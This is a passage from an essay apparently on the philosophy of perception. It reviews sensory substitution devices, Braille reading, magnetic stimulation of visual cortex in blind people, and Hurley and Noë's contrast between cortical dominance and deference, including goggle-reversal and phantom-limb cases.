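| Upright or level stripes | Six blind users with 15–40 hours of practice | Almost no errors, in 1.2 seconds |
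| Which edge of a tilted checkerboard is farther away | The same six users | 83% correct, in 8.4 seconds |
| About 25 everyday objects | Seven users, blind from birth, with over 40 hours | Up to 15 minutes for a new object, often under 10 seconds by its fifth showing |

Six sighted people judged the same stripes and checkerboard by looking at a screen that showed which vibrators were on. They did no better than the blind users with the stripes, but with the checkerboard they scored 97 per cent and took 2.8 seconds. White and colleagues attribute the errors more to the coarse grid than to the skin, because even the sighted group made some mistakes. But they also found that switching off half the vibrators made surprisingly little difference when users had to detect small details inside a shape, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

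The experienced users could also describe objects arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another. They judged distance by treating objects higher in the picture as farther away. One of them, a psychologist blind from birth, had taught students for years that an object takes up more of the visual field as it gets closer. He first perceived this himself in the chair, when an object approached the camera and its pattern spread across his back.

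Blind people and blindfolded sighted people learned at about the same rate, so learning the skill does not seem to require visual memories. It is therefore reasonable to study what the experience is like mainly in people blind from birth.

Bach-y-Rita and colleagues report that later users batted a ball as it rolled off a table with over 95 per cent accuracy, and that one blind worker did inspection and assembly on an electronics production line by pressing his abdomen against a 100-point display. Bach-y-Rita acknowledged to the science writer Carl Zimmer (1993) that all of this had happened in rooms with little clutter and strong contrast, where a user might take a minute to recognise a face. Stiles, in a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, likewise finds that people can learn to use the devices but that their value in rehabilitation is limited.

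Sound can carry finer detail than touch. Adults blind from birth who were trained to use the vOICe have scored above the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness on a standard eye-chart test. Jicol and colleagues (2020) had visually impaired people and blindfolded sighted people navigate a space using the vOICe, their sense of their own movement, or both. Both groups became more accurate with the device over repeated trials, but only the visually impaired group benefited from combining it with self-motion. People who live without sight may therefore combine the new signals with ordinary movement more easily than blindfolded volunteers do.

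### Where the object seems to be

Distal attribution is perceiving a stimulus as coming from an object out in space rather than from the skin or the ear. The first users reported it without prompting. Active Archives' *A vision substitution system* includes passages from the 1969 paper about six blind people with extensive training. The stimulation seemed to them to come from in front of the camera, not from the vibrators behind them.

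People's perceptions depended on whether they controlled the camera. White and colleagues found that people described feelings on their backs while the camera was fixed, and objects in front of them once they could move it. Hurley and Noë cite Bach-y-Rita's finding that users felt only touch if someone else moved the camera, even though the pattern on the skin still changed. White and colleagues proposed that people attribute the stimulation to a stable outside world if and only if its shifts exactly match their own movements. They offered this as a plausible hypothesis, based on remarks from training sessions, without counts of how many people said what.

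Siegle and Warren (2010) tested distal attribution with a much simpler device, a light sensor worn on one finger that drove a single vibrator on the back. Participants judged how far away a light was. One group attended to the light's position in space, and the other to their arm movements and the vibration. Only the group that attended to the light improved with practice. Both groups could move freely, so the match between movement and stimulation was apparently not enough, and it also seems to matter what people take the stimulation to be about.

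Moving the camera seems to help users locate objects in space, but it matters less for recognition. Experienced users judged the direction of stripes quickly and accurately with a fixed camera, although White and colleagues had first thought that users could identify little without moving it.

Even if distal attribution were well established, it would not show that an experience is visual. Someone who hears a dog barking across the street perceives a distant thing without seeing it. In an example from Bach-y-Rita and colleagues, a blind person using a long cane notices the kerb and the puddle at the cane's tip and is unaware of any sensation in the hand. This is no reason to say that the person sees the kerb. Some visual experiences also lack distal attribution. An afterimage, for example, does not seem to be an object in the room.

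Many blind people could sense an obstacle before they touched it, and felt it as pressure on the face. Ptito, Bleau and colleagues (2021), in *Brain-Machine Interfaces to Assist the Blind*, trace this "facial vision" back to Diderot in 1749. Experiments around the time of the Second World War showed that people lost the ability when their ears were plugged, so they had been using echoes. Information from their ears felt like touch, and although they described the feeling sincerely, they were wrong about which sense they were using. We could likewise learn something about a device user's experience from a report of "seeing" without learning how the experience arises.

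### People who have never seen

In 1974, Gerard Guarniero, who was blind from birth, published an account of his three weeks of training with the chair system. At first the sensations seemed to be on his back, but this stopped soon after he learned to scan with the camera, and he became less and less aware of the vibrating pins. He then perceived objects as having a top, bottom, left and right, but no depth, within an ordered two-dimensional space.

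Guarniero's account is good evidence of distal attribution and of a somewhat picture-like arrangement. It cannot by itself show that his experience was visual in quality, because he had no experience of sight to compare it with. The same would be true if he had called it "seeing", a word blind people use freely in everyday speech.

The vOICe's website publishes comments from users, which its developer selected and says are not representative. One user, whom the site calls MT, had been blind since birth. After a short time with a camera, she could tell a CD from a floppy disk on her desk without touching either. She wrote that she had heard "this thing" and thought it was a circle, and explained that everything has its own sound, so someone who knows the principles can work out what is there. The process she describes at this early stage seems like recognising an object by its sound, although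 she does use the word "seeing".

Bach-y-Rita noticed that even experienced blind users, who had learned to perceive faces and printed pictures through the touch device, felt no emotion in response and were very disappointed. A man could recognise his wife's or girlfriend's face, but it conveyed no feeling, which he found unpleasant, and a magazine centrefold had no effect either. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues compare this to swear words in a language learned as an adult, which a speaker understands without feeling their force. They suggest that emotional responses might develop over long use, and mention a blind infant who smiled on recognising a toy and a blind ten-year-old enchanted by a candle flame.

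An experience can be visual without stirring emotion, since many ordinary sights leave people unmoved. But the lack of emotion matters for P2, the premise that the functional role is the usual one. Seeing a loved face normally causes pleasure, and these users recognized such faces through the device without feeling that pleasure. If a functional role includes such effects, the device did not reproduce the role of seeing a face, so a difference in the experience would not count against the claim that an experience's character depends on its functional role.

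### People who once saw

The most vivid reports come from people who lost their sight later in life. One woman, called PF on The vOICe's website, wore the device daily at home and described how her experience changed in comments from 2000 to 2002. At first she noticed only changing patterns of sound and learned what a doorway or a blind sounded like. After some months the sounds receded into the background, and one day, as she turned back to her kitchen sink, she was stunned to find that the bowl seemed to have depth. Some months earlier, she had compared the view to looking through "dirty glasses", which show shapes but not fine details. She still heard music and voices as sounds, but the device's output seemed to lie in a band across her eyes. By 2002 she described white light that faded through grey to black, and insisted that this was sight and not just sound.

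PF knew that memory contributed. She was familiar with her own rooms, wrote that her mind filled in the rest of the picture, and identified some things from her memories of sight. But memory alone does not explain how she noticed a picture on her bedroom wall that she had forgotten was there. She must have learned from the sound that something rectangular was in that place, though memory may still have given that information its visual form. She could also still perceive some light with her left eye, which she distinguished from the light that the device seemed to produce.

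Jamie Ward and Meijer studied PF and another late-blind user in 2010. Both users described detailed visual experience that developed within months of immersive use and kept changing for years. Ward and Meijer thought this experience probably depended on the users' earlier sight, including their knowledge of shapes and perspective. The users also had visual experience when they were not wearing the device, so Ward and Meijer suggested that they had acquired synaesthesia, a condition in which one kind of stimulus regularly triggers a second kind of experience, as when a letter evokes a colour. Because PF appears in both, the website and the 2010 study are not independent evidence.

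*A case study in phenomenology of visual experience with retinal prosthesis* (2022) describes a man who went blind in adulthood and used both a retinal implant, the Argus II, and the EyeMusic, which converts images and their colours into musical sounds. He found the EyeMusic richer and more like second nature, although only the implant stimulates the eye. After long use, sounds began to evoke visual impressions, mainly of colours. He could recognise these as visual because he had once seen colours, but for the same reason his case cannot separate the effect of the device from that of memory.

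Some users of tactile devices have made similar reports. In *Recruitment of occipital cortex during sensory substitution training linked to subjective experience*, Ortiz, Poch and colleagues (2011) trained 18 blind and 10 blindfolded sighted people for three months to identify geometric figures with a tactile device. Both groups improved, and seven of the blind participants spontaneously reported visual sensations. The researchers linked these sensations to activity in the occipital cortex, which normally handles vision.

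If a sound or a touch seems visual because it has come to drive visual cortex, the character of the experience follows the cortical area, as William James would have predicted. The most striking reports of sight through a device may therefore count against C1, the claim that character follows role rather than cortical area. They would support C1 only if the same change occurred without help from a visual cortex that had once processed sight.

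An experiment with illusions suggests that past visual experience affects perception through these devices. A vertical line usually looks longer than a horizontal line of the same length. Renier, Bruyer and De Volder (2006) presented such lines through a device that turns images into sound, and found the illusion in sighted people but not in people who had been blind from an early age. Because both groups heard the same sounds, the illusion must have come from something the sighted participants brought to the task, such as visual imagery or habits of perception formed by seeing.

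### Is it touch, vision or neither?

The view that the experience becomes vision-like relies mostly on how users interact with objects. Hurley and Noë point out that a device user perceives only the facing side of an object, stops perceiving it when something opaque blocks it, and brings hidden parts into view by moving around it. The object takes up more of the field as the user approaches and swings to the right as the user turns left. These regularities hold for sight but not for ordinary touch, and on their account a practical grasp of them makes an experience visual. O'Regan agrees, and holds that the sensation is visual only to the extent that the device and the user's abilities allow interaction of a visual kind. He adds that the change comes within hours, if not minutes, which he thinks is too fast for the cortex to rewire.

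This view explains why control of the camera matters so much. It also gives a reason to expect only a partial likeness to sight, since the devices lack most of the colour, detail and speed of normal vision, and blinking has no effect on a camera. Some philosophers go further and count the result as real vision. Bach-y-Rita mentions Morgan as one of them in *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness*.

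The argument shows only a similarity in structure, so a critic can accept all of it and still deny that the quality is visual. Hurley and Noë would reply that once someone understands these patterns of interaction, no further quality remains to be explained. But that is the point in dispute, and the devices cannot establish it unless people who have never seen also report a change in quality beyond a change in where things seem to be.

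Ned Block (2003) and Jesse Prinz (2006) hold that the experience still belongs to the sense the device stimulates. In Block's view, users of the chair perceive space through tactile sensation. People who use a cane also perceive space through touch, so he can accept that chair users perform well and perceive objects as being at a distance without supposing that the quality of their experience has changed. Even Hurley and Noë allow that trained users may still feel sensations on the back if they attend to them. A magnetic pulse over the visual cortex makes some early-blind people trained on tongue displays feel tingling on the tongue, which also fits the view that their experience is tactile. With devices that use sound, changing the code to make parts of an image easier to tell apart by ear has helped novices reconstruct the image, even when the change removed some information. The way hearing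 groups sounds evidently still shapes what beginners can extract.

Kiverstein and Farina, in *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend the Conscious Mind?*, argue that all users of the tongue display have tactile sensations, but that skilled users' perceptual experience is not merely tactile. PF's reports would fit a similar view about sound, since she could hear the soundscapes when she concentrated on them and otherwise forgot to listen. Block could answer that attention alone explains this, because people also stop noticing the sound of a familiar voice while following what the speaker says.

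Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray similarly compare substitution to reading, a trained skill. A fluent reader sees the letters and goes straight to the words, but can turn back to the letters at any time. The skill builds on an existing sense without turning it into another one. MT's remark about learning the principles fits this account, as does Bach-y-Rita's comparison with a language learned late in life. The account also predicts White and colleagues' finding that users recognised everyday objects faster as their "vocabulary" grew.

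Some users of the chair ducked when someone suddenly turned the zoom lever, which made the pattern on their skin expand as if an object were approaching. Reading is a less obvious model for this response, since people do not usually duck at written words. However, a sudden spread of vibration across the back might startle anyone, so the observation would be stronger with a control. If users ducked at an expanding pattern but not at an equally sudden burst of vibration without the expansion, it would be harder to claim that they were only interpreting a code.

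In *Neither Touch nor Vision*, Farina describes the dispute between Block and Prinz on one side and Hurley and Noë on the other as a stalemate, and turns to newer proposals, including artificial synaesthesia. The vOICe's *Artificial Synesthesia for Synthetic Vision* uses this term for synaesthesia that a person learns through a machine's mapping from one sense to another. The idea fits PF and the EyeMusic user well, since both had a visual experience in addition to the sound that triggered it. It fits people blind from birth less well if the second experience has to be visual, since Guarniero reported a new spatial order but no light or colour. Their experience may be better described as a form of perception that draws on touch or hearing but matches neither touch nor vision.

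The evidence for visual quality comes mainly from people who could once see, and synaesthesia or imagery explains it at least as well as the new patterns of movement do. For people blind from birth, the reports support distal attribution and a space organised somewhat like a picture, but they do not settle whether the experience has the quality of touch, vision or something else. The evidence from these devices therefore supports P3, the premise about experiential character, less than Hurley and Noë need.

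### Observations that would separate the verdicts

The best testimony would come from someone blind from birth who used a device for years and then gained sight through surgery. That person could compare using the device with seeing, before learning to connect the two experiences.

| Verdict | What this person should report on first seeing |
|---|---|
| It had become vision-like | Sight has something familiar about it, although it is much richer |
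| It had stayed touch or hearing | Sight is a new kind of experience, and the device never felt like it |
| It was a skill like reading | Sight is new, and the device had given knowledge of shapes through touch or hearing |
| It was a new form of perception | Sight is new, and the device felt like neither sight nor ordinary touch or hearing |
| It was acquired synaesthesia | Sight is familiar only in those respects, such as light, that the device had evoked |

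Even this comparison would need care. Macpherson (2014) asks whether an experience must have certain structural features to be visual. Without an agreed list of these features, two people could describe the same resemblance and classify it differently. A witness who recognised only the layout of objects would not settle the disagreement between Hurley and Noë on one side and Block on the other. The witness would also have to say whether the quality of the experience was similar. The table also does little to distinguish between reading and touch that supports spatial perception, and the startle test with a proper control would help more.

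A simpler experiment could test the synaesthesia account in late-blind users like PF. They would hear soundscapes of unfamiliar scenes, first while controlling the camera and then as recordings. The visual experience should survive the loss of control if sounds trigger it in the way that a letter triggers a colour, but should weaken or vanish if it depends on the current match between movement and sound. Hurley and Noë could accept that it survives in a practised user, since a sighted person still sees when someone else pushes their wheelchair. Their account more firmly predicts that beginners blind from birth who train only on recordings should never develop the vision-like experience, even if they learn to identify as many objects as people who control the camera.

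## What blind people feel when their visual cortex is active

Many blind people's visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, a script of raised dots, with their fingertips. Unlike a rewired ferret, they can say what a stimulus feels like. Researchers can also excite their visual cortex directly with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which sends a magnetic pulse through the skull. In sighted people, a pulse over the visual cortex can produce a phosphene, a flash of light without a visible source. A blind person should also see a phosphene if the character of an experience depends on which cortical area is active, but should feel a touch if it depends on the role that area has taken on.

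The pulse also avoids a problem with Braille reading, where the signals start in the fingertips and so Müller's doctrine predicts a feeling of touch too. The pulse can activate the visual cortex with nothing under the finger. Years of signals from the skin may have changed the cortex, but the skin contributes nothing at that moment.

### Braille readers in the scanner

Norihiro Sadato and others reported in 1996 that the primary visual cortex became active when blind people read Braille. *Neural networks for Braille reading by the blind* (Sadato, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 1998) extended this work with eight proficient readers. The researchers used positron emission tomography, which follows a radioactive tracer in the blood to show where blood flow has increased. A new string of eight Braille letters appeared under the reader's index finger every 2.4 seconds. In some scans nearly all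 the strings were words, and the reader responded only to the occasional non-word. In others nearly all were non-words, and the reader responded only to the occasional word. Accuracy averaged about 96 per cent.

Reading increased blood flow in the primary visual cortex of both hemispheres compared with rest, whichever hand the person used. Whether most of the strings were words made no significant difference.

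In a further experiment without Braille, six other blind people and ten sighted people felt pairs of grooves and judged whether their angles or widths matched, or compared raised capital letters. In the blind group, activity rose in the primary visual cortex and nearby areas on the underside of the occipital lobe, and fell in the secondary somatosensory area, which normally helps to process touch. The sighted group showed the reverse pattern. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (92.5 per cent for the blind and 87.1 per cent for the sighted). Sadato and colleagues concluded that, in blind people, touch signals take a different route, to regions that normally distinguish shapes by sight. Other studies have found that language also activates blind people's visual cortex, so the grooves are useful evidence because judging them requires no language.

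Visual imagery could explain some of this activity in people who once saw, since someone who feels a key may also picture it. Imagery is a poor explanation for the activity in the four Braille readers who were blind at birth. *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness* makes the same point about people who had never seen and were using a tongue display. Their occipital cortex responded during the task, but sighted users' did not.

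However, a region can respond to touch without helping the person feel anything. Silson, Gouws and colleagues (2022), in *In a case of longstanding low vision regions of visual cortex*, studied a 60-year-old man, S, who had normal sight until he was about six and very poor sight afterwards. He could read Braille by touch and greatly magnified print by eye. Braille letters activated the part of his visual cortex that normally serves the centre of gaze, but pulses there impaired his recognition of the letters no more than they did for three sighted people. Pulses over the somatosensory cortex did impair his recognition, so the method could detect an effect.

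Silson and colleagues suggest that the activity in S came from existing connections between touch and vision that had become stronger or more visible, and that it served no useful function. The study tested only one patient, who could still see, with only 30 test trials per condition, so it provides little evidence about people with no sight. But it shows why a scan alone cannot establish P1, the premise that an unusual cortical area performs the function.

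### Disturbing the readers

In 1997, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues tested whether blind people need their visual cortex to read by touch. They applied trains of magnetic pulses to several cortical areas while people blind from an early age identified Braille letters or raised Roman letters. Pulses over the occipital cortex caused errors with both. Occipital stimulation did not impair sighted people's ability to identify the Roman letters by touch, although similar stimulation disrupts their vision.

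Some of the blind participants said that dots seemed to be missing, or that they felt extra dots. These remarks are evidence about what the experience was like, as well as how well the participants read, because the extra dots seemed to be dots under the finger, not points of light. However, the finger was resting on real letters throughout, so the pulses may have distorted an experience of touch that other parts of the brain were producing.

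Kupers, Pappens and Maertens de Noordhout (2007), in *rTMS of the occipital cortex abolishes Braille reading and repetition priming*, also found that blind people made significantly more errors reading Braille after repeated pulses over the occipital cortex, but not after pulses over the primary somatosensory cortex. The occipital pulses removed the usual benefit of rereading the same material. Because the errors came after the pulses, the clicking of the coil and the twitching of scalp muscles are unlikely to explain them.

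*Alexia for Braille following bilateral occipital stroke in an early blind woman* (Hamilton, Keenan and colleagues, 2000) describes a skilled Braille reader, blind from birth, who could no longer read Braille after a stroke damaged both occipital lobes, though her sense of touch seemed otherwise unchanged. The stroke affected a much larger area than a magnetic pulse does, and stroke damage is not confined to single cortical areas. But the case makes it hard to argue that the visual cortex of blind readers is active during Braille reading without contributing to it.

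The woman's case is weaker evidence about the character of experience. If her visual cortex had been producing her experience of touch, losing it should have changed how things felt to her in general, and apparently it did not. She may have lost the ability to combine dots into letters while each dot felt much as it had before. A brain area can do the spatial analysis that a touch task requires without being what makes the result feel like touch.

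*Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* mentions a middle-aged blind man who had difficulty reading Braille during visual hallucinations and could read normally again when they ended. If the same cortex produced the hallucinations and supported his Braille reading, its activity could still have a visual character even though he also used it for touch. One case cannot rule out a common cause, such as a general disturbance of the brain, but it is a reason not to assume that a region that helps with touch can no longer produce visual experience.

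Experiments on sighted people support this warning. Bola, Matuszewski and colleagues tested 17 women after eight months of lessons in reading Braille by touch (*Functional hierarchy for tactile processing in the visual cortex of sighted adults*, 2019). Pulses over early visual cortex made them less accurate if they arrived 120 to 220 milliseconds after a letter appeared. Pulses over the visual word form area, a region further along the visual system that responds to written words, had the same effect at 320 to 420 milliseconds. Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues had earlier found that pulses to the word form area made nine sighted learners less accurate with Braille words (*Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers*, 2016).

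These women had normal or corrected vision and presumably still used their visual cortex to see. The result differs from Cohen's finding in sighted people, perhaps because Bola and colleagues trained their participants for a long time and timed the pulses closely. A reading error caused by occipital pulses is therefore compatible with a visual cortex that still produces ordinary vision, so evidence about the character of experience has to come from what people feel.

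### Pulses felt on the tongue and fingers

Kupers, Fumal and colleagues (2006), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia*, applied magnetic pulses over the visual cortex and asked people what they felt. They did this before and after training with a tongue display, to see whether learning to use touch in a new way changed the sensations.

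| Participants | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | Three felt something in the fingertips | Three early-blind people and one late-blind person felt something on the tongue |
| Sighted controls | – | They saw phosphenes and felt nothing on the tongue |

The sensations on the tongue were somatotopically organised, with different places on the cortex corresponding in an orderly way to different places on the body. Expectation would not easily produce this order. People who had just spent hours with a display on the tongue might expect to feel something there, but they are unlikely to know which part of the tongue should go with which position of the coil. The sighted controls had the same training and might have had the same expectations, yet they saw light. However, a bright flash could have distracted them from a faint tingle.

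Maurice Ptito and others in the same group published a second experiment in 2008, on the fingers. They moved the coil over the whole occipital cortex of early-blind people and blindfolded sighted people, giving one pulse at a time. The sighted group again reported only phosphenes. Some of the blind people felt touches on their fingers, and the sites for different fingers again had an orderly arrangement across the visual cortex. People who read Braille for more hours a day, read it faster or had more dexterous fingers tended to have more sites that produced these sensations.

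The link with reading suggests that years of use shaped the response, as the tongue training seems to have done over a much shorter period. It could also mean that keen Braille readers are better at noticing faint fingertip sensations. Moving the coil to places that should not produce a touch sensation, without telling the participant, would help distinguish these explanations.

Both experiments also had few participants, and some of the blind participants felt no touch at all. One possible reason is that the visual cortex of blind people does several jobs. According to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*, occipital pulses make early-blind people worse at locating sounds and remembering words as well as at identifying Braille. A pulse does not reproduce the pattern of activity for any one of these tasks, so there may be no single experience it should evoke. Differences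 in how the cortex folds beneath the coil might also matter. But these are explanations after the fact, and a theory that predicts a feeling of touch from activity in a region used for touch must also predict when the feeling will be absent.

Ptito and his co-workers interpreted the finger sensations as cortical deference, in which experience takes on the character of the new input. The reports are better evidence for deference than reading errors are, because participants described feeling a pulse-induced sensation on a part of the body that nothing was touching. They are also better evidence than the ferret's choice of spout, because a person who says that their tongue tingles is describing the experience itself.

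Even so, someone blind from birth might fail to recognize a faint visual experience because, like Guarniero, they have no memory of sight to compare it with. This is less plausible for a tingle on one side of the tongue than for a vague flicker with no location, but some doubt remains. The late-blind participant in the tongue experiment is therefore especially helpful, since a person who once saw should be able to tell a flash from a touch.

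### Could the touch areas be producing the feeling?

A pulse makes nerve fibres near the coil fire, and the fibres carry activity to other areas. If a pulse over the visual cortex also excites the somatosensory cortex, the feeling on the tongue may arise there. William James could then accept every report and say that the person feels a touch because activity has spread through the visual cortex to the area that normally produces touch.

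Ptito and his co-workers infer that early-blind people have a pathway of several linked neurons between the somatosensory and visual cortex, and use it to explain how touch signals reach the visual cortex. But connections between cortical areas often run in both directions, so signals could also travel from the visual cortex to the somatosensory cortex.

Correlations between the two regions' activity do not settle how strong this pathway is. *Prevalence of increases in functional connectivity in visual, somatosensory and language areas* lists several studies that found weaker correlations between visual and somatosensory areas in blind people at rest, and others that found stronger correlations between particular areas or during tasks. A weak correlation at rest would not prevent a strong pulse from crossing the pathway.

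Two findings already described count against the idea that the touch areas alone are responsible. Blind people made more Braille errors after occipital pulses but not after pulses over the primary somatosensory cortex, which is surprising if the occipital pulses worked only by disturbing that area. Their secondary somatosensory area also became less active when they judged grooves. But both findings concern task performance, and neither shows where activity spread when someone felt a tingle on the tongue.

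An experiment could test this by using repeated pulses to make the somatosensory cortex less responsive, then giving single pulses over the visual cortex. The feeling should weaken or disappear if the somatosensory cortex produces it, but remain if the visual cortex can produce it alone. Recording the brain's electrical activity at the same time would show whether the feeling occurs only when the pulse's effects reach the somatosensory cortex.

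Because the activity may have spread beyond the visual cortex, the reports cannot establish that the visual cortex itself now produces experiences of touch. They still support the conclusion that activity in the visual cortex is not sufficient for visual experience, because if it were, the pulse should have produced something visual as well as the touch. A defender of James would have to say either that the pulse did produce something visual but nobody recognised it, or that cortex deprived of sight from early in life has lost whatever made its activity visual. The second reply requires giving up the simple view that the location of brain activity determines the character of the experience, and moves towards an identity theory that identifies experiences with brain processes.

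A visual cortex that has come to excite touch areas has a changed role, so functionalists would expect its activity to produce a feeling of touch. But because the activity reaches touch areas, the experiments do not separate functionalism from the view that touch always depends on somatosensory cortex. They also do not fully separate role from input, because the years of reading that gave the visual cortex its new tasks also brought it signals from the skin. Müller's followers can therefore say that the origin of those signals determined what kind of feeling the cortex produces.

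### Blind from birth or blind later

In the Braille study by Sadato and colleagues, primary visual cortex was active both in the four readers blind at birth and in the four who lost their sight later, with no significant difference between the groups. But the later-blind readers had all become completely blind by age 13, and two of them had seen very badly from birth, so the study provides little evidence about people who lose their sight as adults.

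In 1999, Cohen's group published tests of people who became blind later. Silson and colleagues report that occipital pulses had little effect on Braille reading in people whose blindness began after about age 14. This suggests that the visual cortex can take on a necessary role in touch only before a certain age, and it fits James's decision to limit his claim to adults.

The age limit does not apply to every effect. Merabet and colleagues (2008), in *Rapid and reversible recruitment of early visual cortex for touch*, blindfolded sighted adults for five days while they trained intensively on touch. By the end, their occipital cortex responded to touch, and pulses over it disrupted their recognition of Braille characters. The effect was gone a day after they took off the blindfolds. Five days is too short for much new long-distance wiring, so the visual cortex probably used connections it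 already had. Researchers dispute whether this counts as reorganisation, and *Against cortical reorganisation* extends the dispute to people born blind.

Touch acuity does not reliably indicate how far the takeover of the visual cortex has gone. *Compensatory plasticity* reports conflicting findings on whether blind people have finer touch than sighted people. Sadato (2005) describes an automated test in which blind people had finer touch, regardless of how much they had seen as children. If the visual cortex were the source of that advantage, one might expect the advantage to depend on childhood sight, as the effect of the pulses on Braille reading seems to.

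In people who once saw, parts of the visual cortex seem to keep their old specialities. *Tactile perception recruits functionally related visual areas in the late-blind* (2006) reports that touching a doll's face activated a face area in late-blind people, and that objects moving over the skin activated V5, an area that normally responds to visible movement. The same areas became active when the participants imagined faces or moving patterns. People blind from birth showed no such responses to touch. However, *Neural Pathways Conveying Novisual Information to the Visual Cortex* cites several studies in which V5 did respond to touch in people blind from birth or early life.

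| Finding | Blind from birth or early childhood | Blind later |
|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex active during Braille reading | Yes | Yes, in people completely blind by 13 |
| Occipital pulses cause Braille errors | Yes | Little effect if blindness began after about 14 |
| Touching a face activates the visual face area | Not in people blind from birth | Yes |
| Occipital pulse felt on the tongue after training | Three people | One person |

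The late-blind person who felt the pulse on the tongue does not fit a simple division in which early blindness leads to deference and later blindness to visual experience. Other cases fit it better. In one, a person who had suddenly gone blind saw phosphenes directly in front of them when they heard sounds, and a pulse over the primary visual cortex produced phosphenes in the same place. Signals from sounds had reached this person's visual cortex, but the resulting experience was still visual.

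Ortiz and colleagues found a larger group of exceptions. Seven of their blind trainees reported seeing flashes of light that matched the touches on their skin, and touch produced activity over the occipital cortex in these seven but in none of the other eleven, who had the same training. Activity in the visual cortex went with an experience of light, the opposite of the result in the tongue experiment. If the seven had once seen, both results could be right, because their visual cortex might have kept a visual character that cortex deprived of sight from birth never acquired. If any of them had never seen, their reports would count against cortical deference even in the group where it has the most support.

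## When experience follows the input and when it follows the tissue

In blind people trained with tactile devices, activity in the visual cortex was accompanied by a tingle on the tongue in one experiment and by flashes of light in another. The tingle is an example of what Hurley and Noë call cortical deference, in which experience follows the new input. The flashes are an example of what they call cortical dominance, in which experience follows the tissue. In 2003, Hurley and Noë asked why deference occurs in some cases and dominance in others.

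### Two inputs and two cortical areas

Hurley and Noë distinguish cortical dominance from cortical deference. In their scheme, input A normally reaches cortical area 1 and produces an A-feeling, and input B normally reaches area 2 and produces a B-feeling. Area 2 then loses its input from B, through surgery, injury or a condition present at birth, and receives signals from A instead. If activity in area 2 still produces the B-feeling, the cortex is dominant. If it now produces the A-feeling, the cortex is deferent. For a blind Braille reader, A is touch, B is light, and area 2 is the visual cortex. This is a case of deference because the reader feels the dots rather than seeing them.

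A and B can also belong to one sense, such as touch on the face and touch on the arm.

The scheme covers only the route from the sense organ to the cortex. A camera-to-touch device instead changes the route from object to sense organ, so that distant objects affect the skin as well as, or instead of, the eye. Hurley and Noë call this external rerouting and extend the idea of deference to it. They count it as deference if activity in somatosensory cortex comes to produce a vision-like experience, even though no nerve has been rerouted.

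| Case | Cortical area | New source of its activity | One sense or two | Hurley and Noë's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewired ferrets | Auditory cortex | The eye | Two | Deference |
| Early-blind Braille readers | Visual cortex | The fingertips | Two | Deference |
| Camera-to-touch devices | Somatosensory cortex | Distant objects, through the skin | Two | Deference |
| Reversing goggles | Part of visual cortex | Objects on the opposite side | One | Deference |
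| Touch on a missing arm | Arm area of somatosensory cortex | The face | One | Dominance |
| Coloured hearing | Colour area of visual cortex | Spoken words | Two | Dominance, if extra connections cause it |

### Goggles that swap left and right

Hurley and Noë take their example of deference within one sense from James Taylor's *The Behavioral Basis of Perception* (1962). Taylor studied people who wore goggles that swapped left and right. An object on the left stimulated the part of the visual cortex that normally responds to objects on the right, so it seemed to be on the right. The wearer's right hand appeared on the left but still felt as if it was on the right, and the world seemed to swing round whenever the wearer turned their head.

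Taylor put his goggle wearers through long, demanding practice. One began to see a second, ghostly copy of an object in its true position, and eventually, according to Taylor, objects on the left looked as if they were on the left. The change came piecemeal. After a lot of cycling in the goggles, buildings looked the right way round, but the writing on their signs still looked reversed until the wearer practised reading too. One wearer could take the goggles off or put them on while cycling and notice no aftereffect. The nerves from the eye had not changed course, so if Taylor was right, activity in the same part of the visual cortex at first made objects appear on the right and later on the left.

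Charles Harris argued that the wearers' sense of where their limbs were had changed, rather than their vision, so that the right hand came to feel as if it was on the left, where they saw it. He thought the reversed scene then stopped seeming strange, as mirror writing does with practice, and wearers mistook this familiarity for normal vision.

Hurley and Noë reply that someone who both saw and felt their right hand on the left would make practical mistakes, such as moving a wedding ring to the wrong hand. That person would need a second illusion to cancel the first and avoid these mistakes. They predict that someone with both illusions would have the same experience as someone whose vision had righted itself, because both would have the same practical skills. But this prediction follows from their own theory, so it can't be evidence for it. The ghostly copies are a better argument against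 Harris, who does not explain them.

The piecemeal change is hard to describe on either account. If the whole visual scene turned round, the signs would turn with the buildings. The wearers may instead have regained separate skills and judgements, each tied to something they had practised. Hurley and Noë point out that even Harris accepts that how the arm feels can change without any change in the nerves that serve it, which is still a kind of deference. But this is a much smaller change than one from touch to sight, because it affects only where the arm seems to be.

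### Touches felt on a missing arm

Some people who have lost an arm report that a touch on the face also feels like a touch on the missing hand. In the best-known cases, hot water on the face produced warmth in the hand, and touches at neighbouring points on the face seemed to fall on neighbouring fingers. The face and hand areas lie side by side in the somatosensory cortex. Researchers had found that in monkeys that had lost feeling in an arm long before, the hand area responded to touch on the chin. V. S. Ramachandran and others concluded that signals from the face had spread into the hand area, where they still produced feelings of the hand.

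Amoruso, Terhune and colleagues (2023), in *Reassessing referral of touch following peripheral deafferentation*, tested whether the experimenters' questions could have prompted these reports. They attached small vibrating motors to ten places on the bodies of 18 people who had lost an arm, 19 people born with one hand and 22 people with two hands. They told participants that some vibrations would stimulate a newly discovered kind of nerve fibre that could produce a second sensation, usually on a hand. In fact all the vibrations were ordinary. Before each one, a coloured circle indicated whether a second sensation was likely.

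All three groups reported second sensations at similar rates, and reported more of them when the circle indicated they were likely. Some people born with one hand reported a sensation on the hand they had never had, which suggests that they were partly going along with the instructions. The people with amputations reported face-evoked sensations slightly more often on the missing hand than on the intact one, but that comparison included only ten of them, and the groups did not differ reliably.

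The experiment shows that suggestion can produce such reports, but not that it produces all of them. One participant showed the classic pattern, in which touches on the face are felt in the missing hand, and another said that in daily life he felt touches on his neck in his missing hand. Amoruso and colleagues scanned the participant with the classic pattern and found no unusual similarity between the brain activity for the face and for the missing hand.

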